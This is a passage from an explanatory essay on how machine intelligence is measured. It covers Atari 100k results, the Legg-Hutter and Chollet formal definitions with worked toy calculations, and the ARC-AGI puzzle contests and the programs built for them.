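| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 62 | 697 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 2,778 | 763,477 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 3,348 | 57,403 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 22.5 | 32.1 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 5,728 | 79,348 |

With unlimited practice, Agent57 is clearly the stronger player. But after 1 billion frames, 2,500 times as many as EfficientZero V2 received, it was still losing badly at Pong, which EfficientZero V2 had nearly mastered. The comparison is a little unfair to Agent57, which was designed for very long runs and spends much of its early play exploring. That exploration helps in Private Eye, where points are rare and EfficientZero V2 learned almost nothing.

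The games are the same with or without a limit on practice, but the scores mean different things. Without a limit, a slow learner can make up for its slowness by practising longer, as Agent57 did in Skiing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, list an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores, with 1 as the human level) of 0.49 at the two-hour limit for DreamerV3, a program that learns partly from imagined play. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports 1.46 for nominally the same program after 10 million frames, which is 25 times as much practice, though on a wider set of games. DQN reaches only 0.17 after 10 million frames.

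EfficientZero V2 learns quickly partly because it trains a network to predict what each action will do and how many points it will bring. It runs a tree search on those predictions, and the network then learns from the search, as in AlphaGo Zero. In the General Game Playing competition, the organisers supplied the rules that the search needed. In the Atari games, the program has to infer them from two hours of play, which makes this a much better test of learning.

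*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder in July 2025. Chen and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 1.07 for their program, which beats the human reference in 14 games. They did not compare it with EfficientZero V2, whose mean and median are both higher than their program's 180% and 105%. EfficientZero V2 still scores below a person with similar practice in 11 games, and Breakout and Demon Attack alone account for more than a third of its mean.

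The two-hour limit applies only to play, so a program can train on each stored frame as many times as its developers' computing budget allows. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested a program called BBF with two training updates per decision, to save computation, and got an interquartile mean of 0.84. Chen and colleagues list 1.05 for BBF, which does best with eight updates per decision. Feigenbaum and colleagues then combined five copies of the network and raised their score to 0.96, using about eight times as much computation. A higher score at the two-hour limit can therefore come from a better learning method or from more computation.

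Equal practice also doesn't mean equal experience. A person who sits down at Montezuma's Revenge already knows what ladders, keys and skulls are, while EfficientZero V2 starts each game from scratch. This difference favours the human, so a program that beats the human score in two hours is impressive. As with AlphaZero, the achievement lies in the learning algorithm, which seems to work beyond Atari. *EfficientZero V2* also reports strong results on 40 benchmarks of simulated physical control, such as balancing a pole or making a four-legged figure walk.

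### What developers already know

The two-hour limit doesn't count the time developers spend with the games. Anyone designing a program for Atari 100k can run it on all 26 games, look at the scores, change it and run it again. Each run stays within the limit, but the design benefits from every earlier run. In Chollet's terms, the games are new only to the system, because its developers have already seen them.

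In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road and scores only when it reaches the far side. A program pressing buttons at random will almost never manage this within the limit, as researchers have known for years. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a workaround, inspired by an earlier program, that fixes how often the program acts at random in this game. It scored 6.4, against 0 for DreamerV3 and 30 for the human. The change is small and disclosed in the paper, but it came from people who knew about the problem before the program started playing.

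Researchers also tune their programs in the long-budget work. Kapturowski and colleagues chose MEME's settings using eight of the 57 games on which they then tested it, including Skiing, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. They used the same settings for every game, which prevents the crudest kind of tailoring. But a program with settings picked for the hardest games in the test has an advantage that it would lack on 57 games nobody had seen.

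Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the 26 games in Atari 100k do not require advanced exploration or memory. Kapturowski and colleagues object that the benchmark's limit of two hours of play encourages researchers to focus on games that are easy to explore, and they doubt that some of the others can be learned from scratch in that time. Long training runs therefore remain common. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, reports results after 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play.

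General-purpose models have trained on vast amounts of text but have not practised these games. *AtariBench* (2026) gave vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, ten 30-second runs at each game. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Public specialist programs existed for 16 of the games and came first in 14, so narrow training usually beat broad ability, as in chess. The general-purpose models' prior knowledge is also hard to assess, because people have been publishing advice on these games for over forty years. A good result from a newer model might reflect quick learning during the run or a strategy guide in its training data.

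### Memorised levels

A program can also do well at a known game by memorizing its layout. Chen and colleagues point out that Atari 100k trains and tests programs on identical layouts. In the original environment, the same actions also always produce the same result, so a program could in principle succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of joystick movements. A common safeguard, called sticky actions, makes the game randomly ignore some of the program's choices and repeat its previous action instead. With sticky actions, MEME still passed the human score in all 57 games, but it needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million. A fixed sequence of moves therefore cannot explain MEME's results, though it may still have memorized the layouts.

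Procgen, a set of games that OpenAI released in 2019, tests for this more directly. Software generates each game's levels, so researchers can train a program on some levels and test it on others that follow the same rules. If a program finishes 95% of its training levels and 60% of new ones, the 60% measures what it learned about the game, while the other 35 points depended on those particular training levels. OpenAI found large gaps when it trained programs on few levels, so a high score on familiar levels was poor evidence that a program had learned the game in general. The gaps narrowed as OpenAI added more training levels.

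Chen and colleagues trained their program on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, then tested it on new ones. Its interquartile mean score was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for PPO, a standard learning method. Their method therefore generalizes better than PPO, but these figures cover only the new levels, so they don't measure the gap between either program's scores on training levels and new ones. The improvement was largest in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot. Maze and Heist, which require long plans and seldom give rewards, remained difficult.

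Chen and colleagues used 25 million steps, 250 times the Atari 100k allowance, so their Procgen experiments test generalization after long practice. Combining new levels with a two-hour limit would prevent a program from memorising the test levels or practising for years. But the developers would still know the games and could spend months adjusting a program to the kinds of mazes and enemies that Procgen generates.

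## Two formal definitions of intelligence as learning ability

A game score doesn't account for what the developers knew beforehand or, unless the test sets a limit, how much the program practised. Two mathematical definitions of intelligence are attempts to specify what a test of learning should count. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence by the rewards it can expect across every environment a computer could simulate. In 2019, Chollet defined a system's intelligence by how little knowledge and practice it needs to acquire a skill. Nobody can calculate either score for a real system, but both definitions have led to practical tests.

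### Rewards in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter begin by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition they distilled from about 70 earlier ones. They represent every goal as reward. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. An agent that keeps count of the results can also do well with biased coins.

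Their formula adds up an agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- π is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each action after any given history.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
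- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a trillion random digits have no such shortcut.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which counts as wrong on IQ tests.

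A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Slow learning, however, reduces an agent's reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns reward by alternating between two actions, and the available reward halves each round. An agent that learns the pattern after ten rounds has less than 1% of the total reward left to earn.

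### A toy calculation, and a second language

Suppose that only three environments exist, and that a chess machine and a simple learner earn the following rewards in them.

| Invented environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess machine's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.05 |

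The chess machine scores 0.1 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.017. The learner scores about 0.131, nearly eight times as much, although it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has been rewarded best after each observation.

Describing chess takes far more than ten bits. If its shortest description took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. The weights mean that complex environments have little effect on the score, although Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must also do reasonably well in many of them.

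The length of a program also depends on the language. Legg and Hutter's formula requires a reference machine, which is in effect a programming language for describing environments. Suppose that in a second language the single bit 0 means "chess", and every other program is a 1 followed by its old code. The complexity of chess falls to 1 bit, so its weight rises to 1/2. The other two environments each gain a bit, so their weights fall to 1/16 and 1/64. The chess machine now scores 0.508 and the learner 0.091, although neither machine has changed.

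By a standard theorem, switching languages changes any complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so even a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference machines.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring the score of any policy a computer can follow arbitrarily close to the maximum. The choice can also bring the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum. For a policy of always pressing the left button, for example, the paper constructs weights dominated by an environment that behaves normally while the agent presses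 left but gives no further reward once it presses anything else. Under those weights, an agent has almost no reason to explore.

Hutter helped invent the measure, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) helps explain why by proving that maximal intelligence on this measure is the same as Bayes optimality, which means earning the most reward on average if the chosen weights are the true odds of meeting each environment. An agent that is perfect for one set of odds can be terrible for another. The worst cases need contrived languages, but there is no agreed way to identify a natural one.

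### The AIQ test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the definition into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test generates random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, extended with an instruction that produces random values. It uses each program as an environment. Random generation produces any particular short program more often than any particular long one, so simple environments count for more without anyone calculating Kolmogorov complexity. An agent's AIQ is its average reward across these environments.

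Some programs never stop, so the test discards any that need more than 1,000 steps in a round. It also runs every program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first, followed by three versions of Q-learning (the method on which DQN builds), an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, and a random agent. All the learners did worse in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

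The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to BF, such as allowing more symbols on its tape. This suggests that an ordinary choice of language need not produce absurd rankings. But they tried only one language, and they note that a language built around lists or logical rules would favour agents good with lists or logic.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether AIQ can distinguish general systems from narrow ones, because nobody entered an agent written specifically for random BF programs. Legg and Veness published their code, so developers can study the program that generates the environments and create as many practice environments as they like, even though the agent is tested on ones it has never met. Legg and Veness tuned their own agents by running them with many settings and keeping the best.

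### How developers buy skill

Chollet's definition mainly addresses that kind of preparation, which he calls "buying" skill. His examples include OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the team video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but in a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to win within days.

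A program can solve even intelligence-test puzzles using knowledge its developer built in. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. In Chollet's view, the developer of such a program has done the intelligent part by working out how to solve the puzzles, and the program only records that method.

Even a test with endless new levels may fail to measure developer-aware generalization, which requires tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. Developers who have the level generator can produce as much training data as they want, as they could with AIQ.

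A highly trained system may still be general. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent. Humans also start life with useful priors, such as the expectation that hidden objects still exist.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system *IS* over a chosen scope of tasks as:

```
I(IS, scope) = Avg over T in scope [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ over C in Cur_T ( P_C · GD(IS,T,C) / (P(IS,T) + E(IS,T,C)) ) ]
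```

Here *IS* is the learner, which Chollet separates from the "skill program" it produces. For AlphaZero, the learner would be the training procedure and the skill program would be the finished chess network. *T* is a task, θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω_T is the value the experimenter places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, or one possible course of training. Cur_T is the set of curricula after which the learner reaches θ_T, and P_C is the probability of each.

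The remaining three terms are amounts of information about Sol, the shortest program that solves the task. *H*(Sol) is the length of that program, which is the same quantity as Kolmogorov complexity. *H*(Sol | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol when it can use *X*.

- Priors, *P*(*IS*, *T*), are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start: (*H*(Sol) − *H*(Sol | initial system)) ÷ *H*(Sol).
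- Experience, *E*(*IS*, *T*, *C*), is the relevant new information in the training data. At each step it is *H*(Sol | system) − *H*(Sol | system, new data), and the total is again divided by *H*(Sol). If a slow learner has to see a fact five times, the fact counts each time it still tells the system something.
- Generalisation difficulty, *GD*(*IS*, *T*, *C*), is *H*(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) ÷ *H*(Sol), where TrainSol is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Chollet's wording calls this the share that TrainSol explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, which is what his argument needs.

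Suppose four systems reach a skill of 0.9 at a new game every time they train. The solution is 1,000 bits long, and solving the task has a value of 1. The first system, a quick learner, starts with 100 of those bits and learns the other 900 from practice. The second, a slow learner, starts with the same 100 bits but needs so much repetition that its experience totals 1,900 bits. Developers wrote half the solution into the third system and all of it into the fourth.

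| Invented system | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Half written in advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Fully written in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quick learner's score is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.36. It would fall to 0.18 if the system reached the required skill in only half its training runs. A fixed-domain benchmark would give all four systems 0.9.

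If the simplest program that fits the training examples also solves the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to anyone's score. Taken literally, this means that continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 earns no credit, because the simplest rule that fits the examples, "double the position", also gives the right continuation. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, chose their weights to reward this use of Occam's razor.

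Chollet defends the idea with three labelled points on a line. The first, at −0.75, is false, and the second, at 0.15, is true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the third, at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. He concludes that a system that must handle surprises needs to keep information that the simplest rule discards. Still, finding a simple rule can be very hard, and his formula leaves out that work because it measures only the rule's length.

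### All environments or human tasks

The definitions differ both in the tasks they cover and in the advantages that lower a system's score.

| | Universal intelligence | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every computable environment with limited reward | Tasks the experimenter chooses; he proposes tasks within human experience |
| What sets a task's weight | Its simplicity in the reference language | The value the experimenter gives it |
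| Knowledge from before the test | No penalty | Lowers the score if it is relevant to the task |
| Practice during the test | Costs the reward missed while learning | Lowers the score if it supplies relevant new information |
| Computation | No penalty | No penalty in the main formula |

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They also accept the hardest case for their view, that an impossibly large lookup table would count as intelligent if it did well in a huge range of environments, regardless of how it worked.

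Under Chollet's formula, a table that already held every answer would score zero. The two sides disagree here more about the word "intelligence" than about what the table could do, since a complete table would have an answer for every task. Chollet's formula is more useful for real tables and trained programs, which cover only some tasks, because it distinguishes a system that can learn new tasks from one whose developers happened to prepare it for the task being tested.

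Legg and Hutter regard a focus on human abilities as a bias to remove. They concede that people might not score very highly on the measure they propose, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness describe a little evidence for this from an earlier test, set in small worlds with random rewards and punishments, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

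Chollet takes such cases as a reason to choose openly which tasks a measure of intelligence should cover. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can learn to swim, climb or play basketball, but would be helpless on the surface of Venus.

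A human scope makes comparison with people meaningful, but a system that quickly learned tasks of no interest to humans would get no credit. The experimenter's values also influence the ranking, much as the choice of reference language does in Legg and Hutter's measure. If the scope contained only chess variants, a system that could learn nothing else might come first. Chollet admits that these values are subjective and says he isn't offering the one true definition.

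Neither formula measures self-improvement separately. Legg and Hutter count an agent's rewards, whether it earned them with a fixed method or by rewriting itself. Chollet's basic version resets the system before each task, so a system that became a better learner during one task would lose that gain before the next. He notes that the definition could be extended to lifelong learning. Anything the system carried over would then have to count as a prior or as experience, to the extent that it contained information about the new task's solution.

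### No free lunch, and quantities nobody can compute

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to undermine any measure of general intelligence because it implies that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. If a binary sequence begins 0, 0, 0 and every continuation is equally likely, the next digit is 1 half the time, so guessing 0 is no better than tossing a coin. Edmonds, a critic whom Legg and Hutter answer, concluded that universal intelligence was impossible.

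They reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. Chollet instead concludes from it that every learner needs assumptions suited to its tasks, and the tasks people care about are a small and unusual selection. Both replies rebut the claim of impossibility but leave the choice of assumptions open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them.

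A more practical problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function can stay within a fixed distance of it, and shows that Chollet's ratios depend heavily on the programming language used to measure complexity. Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits higher, the same task's difficulty is 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or almost 1.

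That change would spoil the toy comparison of the four systems, because the formula would no longer penalise, as intended, skill that was programmed in rather than learned. The extra million bits raise generalisation difficulty but cancel out of the differences that define priors and experience. The quick learner would score about 900 and the slow learner about 450, but the fully written program would also score about 900, up from zero.

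Gurevich accepts that one can, in principle, fix a reasonable language in advance. He points out that Chollet proves no theorems with the formulas, and he thinks the approach can do without them. He finds it hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant answered that any such model needs an explanation of which important phenomenon it captures.

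To compare two systems without most of the mathematics, Chollet suggests choosing tasks both can learn, setting a skill level both can reach, and making their priors as similar as possible. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach that level. His ARC puzzles are an attempt to follow these rules. Matching priors is the hard part, because measuring everything a system already knows is generally impractical.

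Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition of intelligence by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, but they can test only for particular regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed. Similarly, a developer could use ordinary engineering to prepare an agent for AIQ, whose environments come from one published program, but could not realistically prepare one for every computable environment, which is what universal intelligence covers.

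Other approximations make complexity computable by changing its definition. In the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, people or programs complete letter sequences of known complexity. This complexity measure combines a program's length with its running time. The series *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*, while *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*. Legg and Hutter criticise the C-test because the solver only predicts and never has to act or explore. Preparing the test also takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

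### Separating generality from capability

Both definitions reduce a system to one number, so an expert in a few difficult tasks can tie with a system that does many easy ones. Measuring capability and generality separately avoids this. The method starts by giving every task a difficulty, *h*, and plotting the share of tasks that the system solves at each difficulty, ψ(*h*). Capability is the area under the curve. Generality depends on whether the successes cover all the easier tasks or are scattered among easy and hard ones:

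spread² = 2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability²

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Suppose the difficulties run evenly from 0 to 10, and half the tasks at each level are chess problems.

| Invented system | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it | 5 | 0 | unlimited |
| Solves every chess problem and nothing else | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it | 2 | 0 | unlimited |

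The chess program and the first system each solve half of all the tasks, so they have the same average score but differ in generality. The last system is weak but fully general, which a single score would not show.

These figures measure what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. A developer who knew the tasks could obtain perfect generality by writing a separate program for each easy one. To measure learning, an examiner would have to use new tasks and plot each system's skill after the same amount of practice.

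The result also depends on the difficulty scale. If the examiner rated every chess problem below 5 and every other task above 5, the chess program would solve all the tasks rated below 5 and none of those above, and its generality would be unlimited.

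## The ARC puzzles and the programs written for them

Chollet published his 2019 definition of intelligence together with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Most puzzles show between two and six pairs of coloured grids as solved examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, which turns the first grid in every pair, the input, into the second, the output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

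The format should make memorisation and statistical learning ineffective because, as *ARC-AGI-3* explains, the answer to one puzzle does not help with another, and a handful of examples is too few to learn from statistically.

### A worked puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle in the ARC style. Programs receive the colours as digits, and in this puzzle 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

```
   Example 1            Example 2              Test
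input    output      input    output      input    output
00006    00000       00666    00000       00300      ?
33000    00000       00000    00000       03330
33000    33000       30000    00000       60000
00000    33000       00000    00666       60000
```

In the first example, a green square moves down one row and a magenta cell disappears. The rule might keep the green shape, the largest, the leftmost or the lowest, and it might move that shape down by one row or all the way to the bottom. The second example removes most of these possibilities. The remaining shape is magenta, and it is the largest but neither the leftmost nor the lowest. It also falls three rows, so shapes must drop to the bottom.

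The rule deletes the two magenta cells in the test grid and moves the green shape down two rows. The answer must be right in every cell, with two black rows at the top, then 00300, then 03330.

To solve this puzzle, a person needs to see touching cells as one object, compare sizes and know that things fall. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls these core knowledge priors, a term from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of what people know at birth or learn very early. The puzzles contain no words, because English text would favour people and programs that knew English.

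This was Chollet's answer to the problem of matching priors. It limits the knowledge that a puzzle requires, but a solver can still have more. No child has a catalogue of the rules used in ARC puzzles, but a developer who has studied hundreds of the puzzles can give one to a program.

### A harder set, and who checks the scores

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same grids and colours as ARC-AGI-1, but the rules take more steps to work out, and some require the solver to treat a shape as a symbol with a meaning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

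The foundation tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people without training to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. The average test-taker scored 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Every puzzle can be solvable despite this average, since different people fail on different puzzles. The target score in the foundation's contests is 85%, which many people would probably miss, so a score below the target is weak evidence that a system lacks generality.

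Both versions have public puzzles that anyone can study, and semi-private and private sets for official scoring. The foundation holds its contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, where teams submit programs that run on the private puzzles without internet access. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

Commercial models are tested on the semi-private set instead. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that the foundation runs and verifies the semi-private tests itself but rarely checks the scores that developers report on the public puzzles. A score of 50% can therefore mean rather different things depending on the set.

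### Searching through hand-written operations

The first ARC contest, on Kaggle in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute-force search over combinations of grid operations that its developer had written.

For the invented puzzle, suppose the library has 100 operations, including "keep the largest shape" and "drop everything to the bottom". The program first tries each operation alone, and none produces the right output for both examples. It then tries all 10,000 ordered pairs, finds that keeping the largest shape and then dropping everything to the bottom works for both, and applies that pair to the test grid. The search takes well under a second on an ordinary computer.

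The number of possible sequences grows quickly with length, from a million with three operations to 100 million with four, so the program can't solve a puzzle that needs five or six steps without some way to guide the search. A missing operation is an even bigger problem, because a program without "keep the largest shape" would have to build it from smaller operations or fail.

This resembles Deep Blue, which also combined fast search with knowledge that people had written in. The ARC program is a little more general because it can solve a puzzle its developer has never seen, if the rule is a short combination of operations in the library. But it can't add to the library or get better with practice, and the operations work only on grids.

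Search over hand-written operations remained dominant for three more years, through two contests that the Swiss organisation Lab42 held in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. The approach still has defenders. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network. AlexNot looks for short programs that reproduce the examples, changes the promising ones bit by bit, and uses hand-written detectors for things like objects to decide what to try.

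AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger also built a version that recovers known equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements. This is some evidence that the search method works on problems other than grid puzzles, though the programmers had to adapt it first.

### Training on the test puzzle

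The foundation's 2024 contest offered over $1 million in prizes and drew 1,430 teams. Neural networks did well for the first time. Test-time training, which updates a model's parameters on a test puzzle's examples before the model answers, raised the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 set to 53.5%.

A neural network can't learn much from two examples, so developers create more from them. Typically, the program hides the output of one example and trains the model to predict it from the other example. The invented puzzle provides two such exercises. The program can turn and mirror the grids into eight orientations, which makes 16 exercises, and swapping the colours in 20 ways brings the total to 320. If it turns the whole puzzle a quarter-turn clockwise, shapes fall to the left in every grid, so the copy is still a consistent puzzle.

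The model trains briefly on these exercises, then answers the real test. The training adapts it to this one rule, which is closer to what Chollet meant by acquiring a skill than running through a fixed list of operations.

The developers still contribute a lot. They choose to rotate, mirror and recolour the grids because they know that these changes usually preserve the rule of an ARC puzzle. The same method would not work on English text, which makes no sense when mirrored. The model has also had earlier training, which may include many puzzles of the same kind. In the usual version, the program restores the original parameters before the next puzzle, so it improves at each puzzle separately without becoming a better learner.

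### o3 and the arrival of reasoning models

ARC Prize published the 2024 contest results on 6 December. Two weeks later, it announced what it called a breakthrough high score by o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. o3 is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it answers. On the invented puzzle, such a model might start with "keep the green shape", reject that rule because the second example contradicts it, and then try "keep the largest shape". A base model has no such stage and must produce the output grid straight away.

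The foundation says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when AI systems began to use fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge, and it regards this as the test's main success. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers made base models bigger and trained them on more data from 2019 to 2024, and the models' scores on other benchmarks kept rising while ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for them. Even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on it. Scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3. The change turned out to matter because reasoning models went on to power widely used coding tools.

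This is a good argument. If ARC-AGI-1 had measured only how much text a model had absorbed, scores should have risen steadily with the amount of training data. Instead, they stayed flat for five years and then jumped when a new kind of model appeared, so researchers learned something from the test that they could not have learned from benchmarks whose scores rose steadily. However, the claim that it is the only such benchmark comes from the organisation that runs it and deserves some caution.

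The contest result of two weeks earlier also limits what the jump can mean, because a specialised program had already solved more than half of the private puzzles. A high score alone therefore no longer identified a general system. o3's result was informative because o3 was a general-purpose model and earlier general-purpose models had failed. ARC-AGI-1 distinguished base models from reasoning models well as long as nobody had prepared either kind for the puzzles, but it was much less discriminating once specialised programs entered.

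The foundation also sees limits in the ability it detected. It argues that reasoning models work reliably only in fields where the base model already has enough knowledge and where the model can get exact feedback on whether its answers are right, and that human reasoning has no such restriction.

### Inventing puzzles to train on

The specialised programs scored lower on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team, scored 24%. The next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%, according to ARC Prize. NVARC prepared a fairly small language model, with 4 billion parameters, using test-time training and synthetic puzzles that software generates in bulk. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at 20 cents per puzzle.

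NVIDIA called the result a breakthrough in "economical AGI-style reasoning" and said that the model had outperformed far larger ones. The model was economical, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a much more expensive reasoning model, had scored 45% on the semi-private set, and NVIDIA's researchers had prepared their model for this type of puzzle. Case and Danger later combined NVARC with AlexNot and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so hand-written search could still solve some puzzles that the trained network missed.

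Synthetic puzzles can also come from the model that trains on them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the loop:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC style.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A checking program tests the answers.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the improved model starts again.

Given the invented puzzle, a model might produce a variant in which only the smallest shape remains and slides to the right. It could write the rule as a short program and run it on random grids to produce the examples and the correct answer. Checking an answer is easy because a computer only has to compare two grids. This process can run without people and produce millions of puzzles.

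Adding a step to each puzzle makes a test much harder to prepare for. As a rough calculation, suppose that each ARC puzzle chains together operations from a set of 300. There are 90,000 ordered pairs of operations, so a million random two-step puzzles would cover each pair about 11 times, and almost no two-step rule would be new to a model trained on them. There are 27 million ordered triples, and a million random three-step puzzles would cover less than 4% of them. But a developer who generated a few hundred million puzzles could cover the triples as well.

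The loop lets a model improve itself within a fixed training procedure, like self-play in AlphaGo Zero. A better model solves harder puzzles and so produces better training material. The loop depends on exact answers, as self-play depends on a clear winner, and the model gets better only at inventing and solving grid puzzles.

After enough rounds, a model may hardly need to learn anything during the test, because it has practised on puzzles very similar to nearly every private one. The foundation believes this has happened with leading reasoning models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

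### Gemini 3 and the colour code

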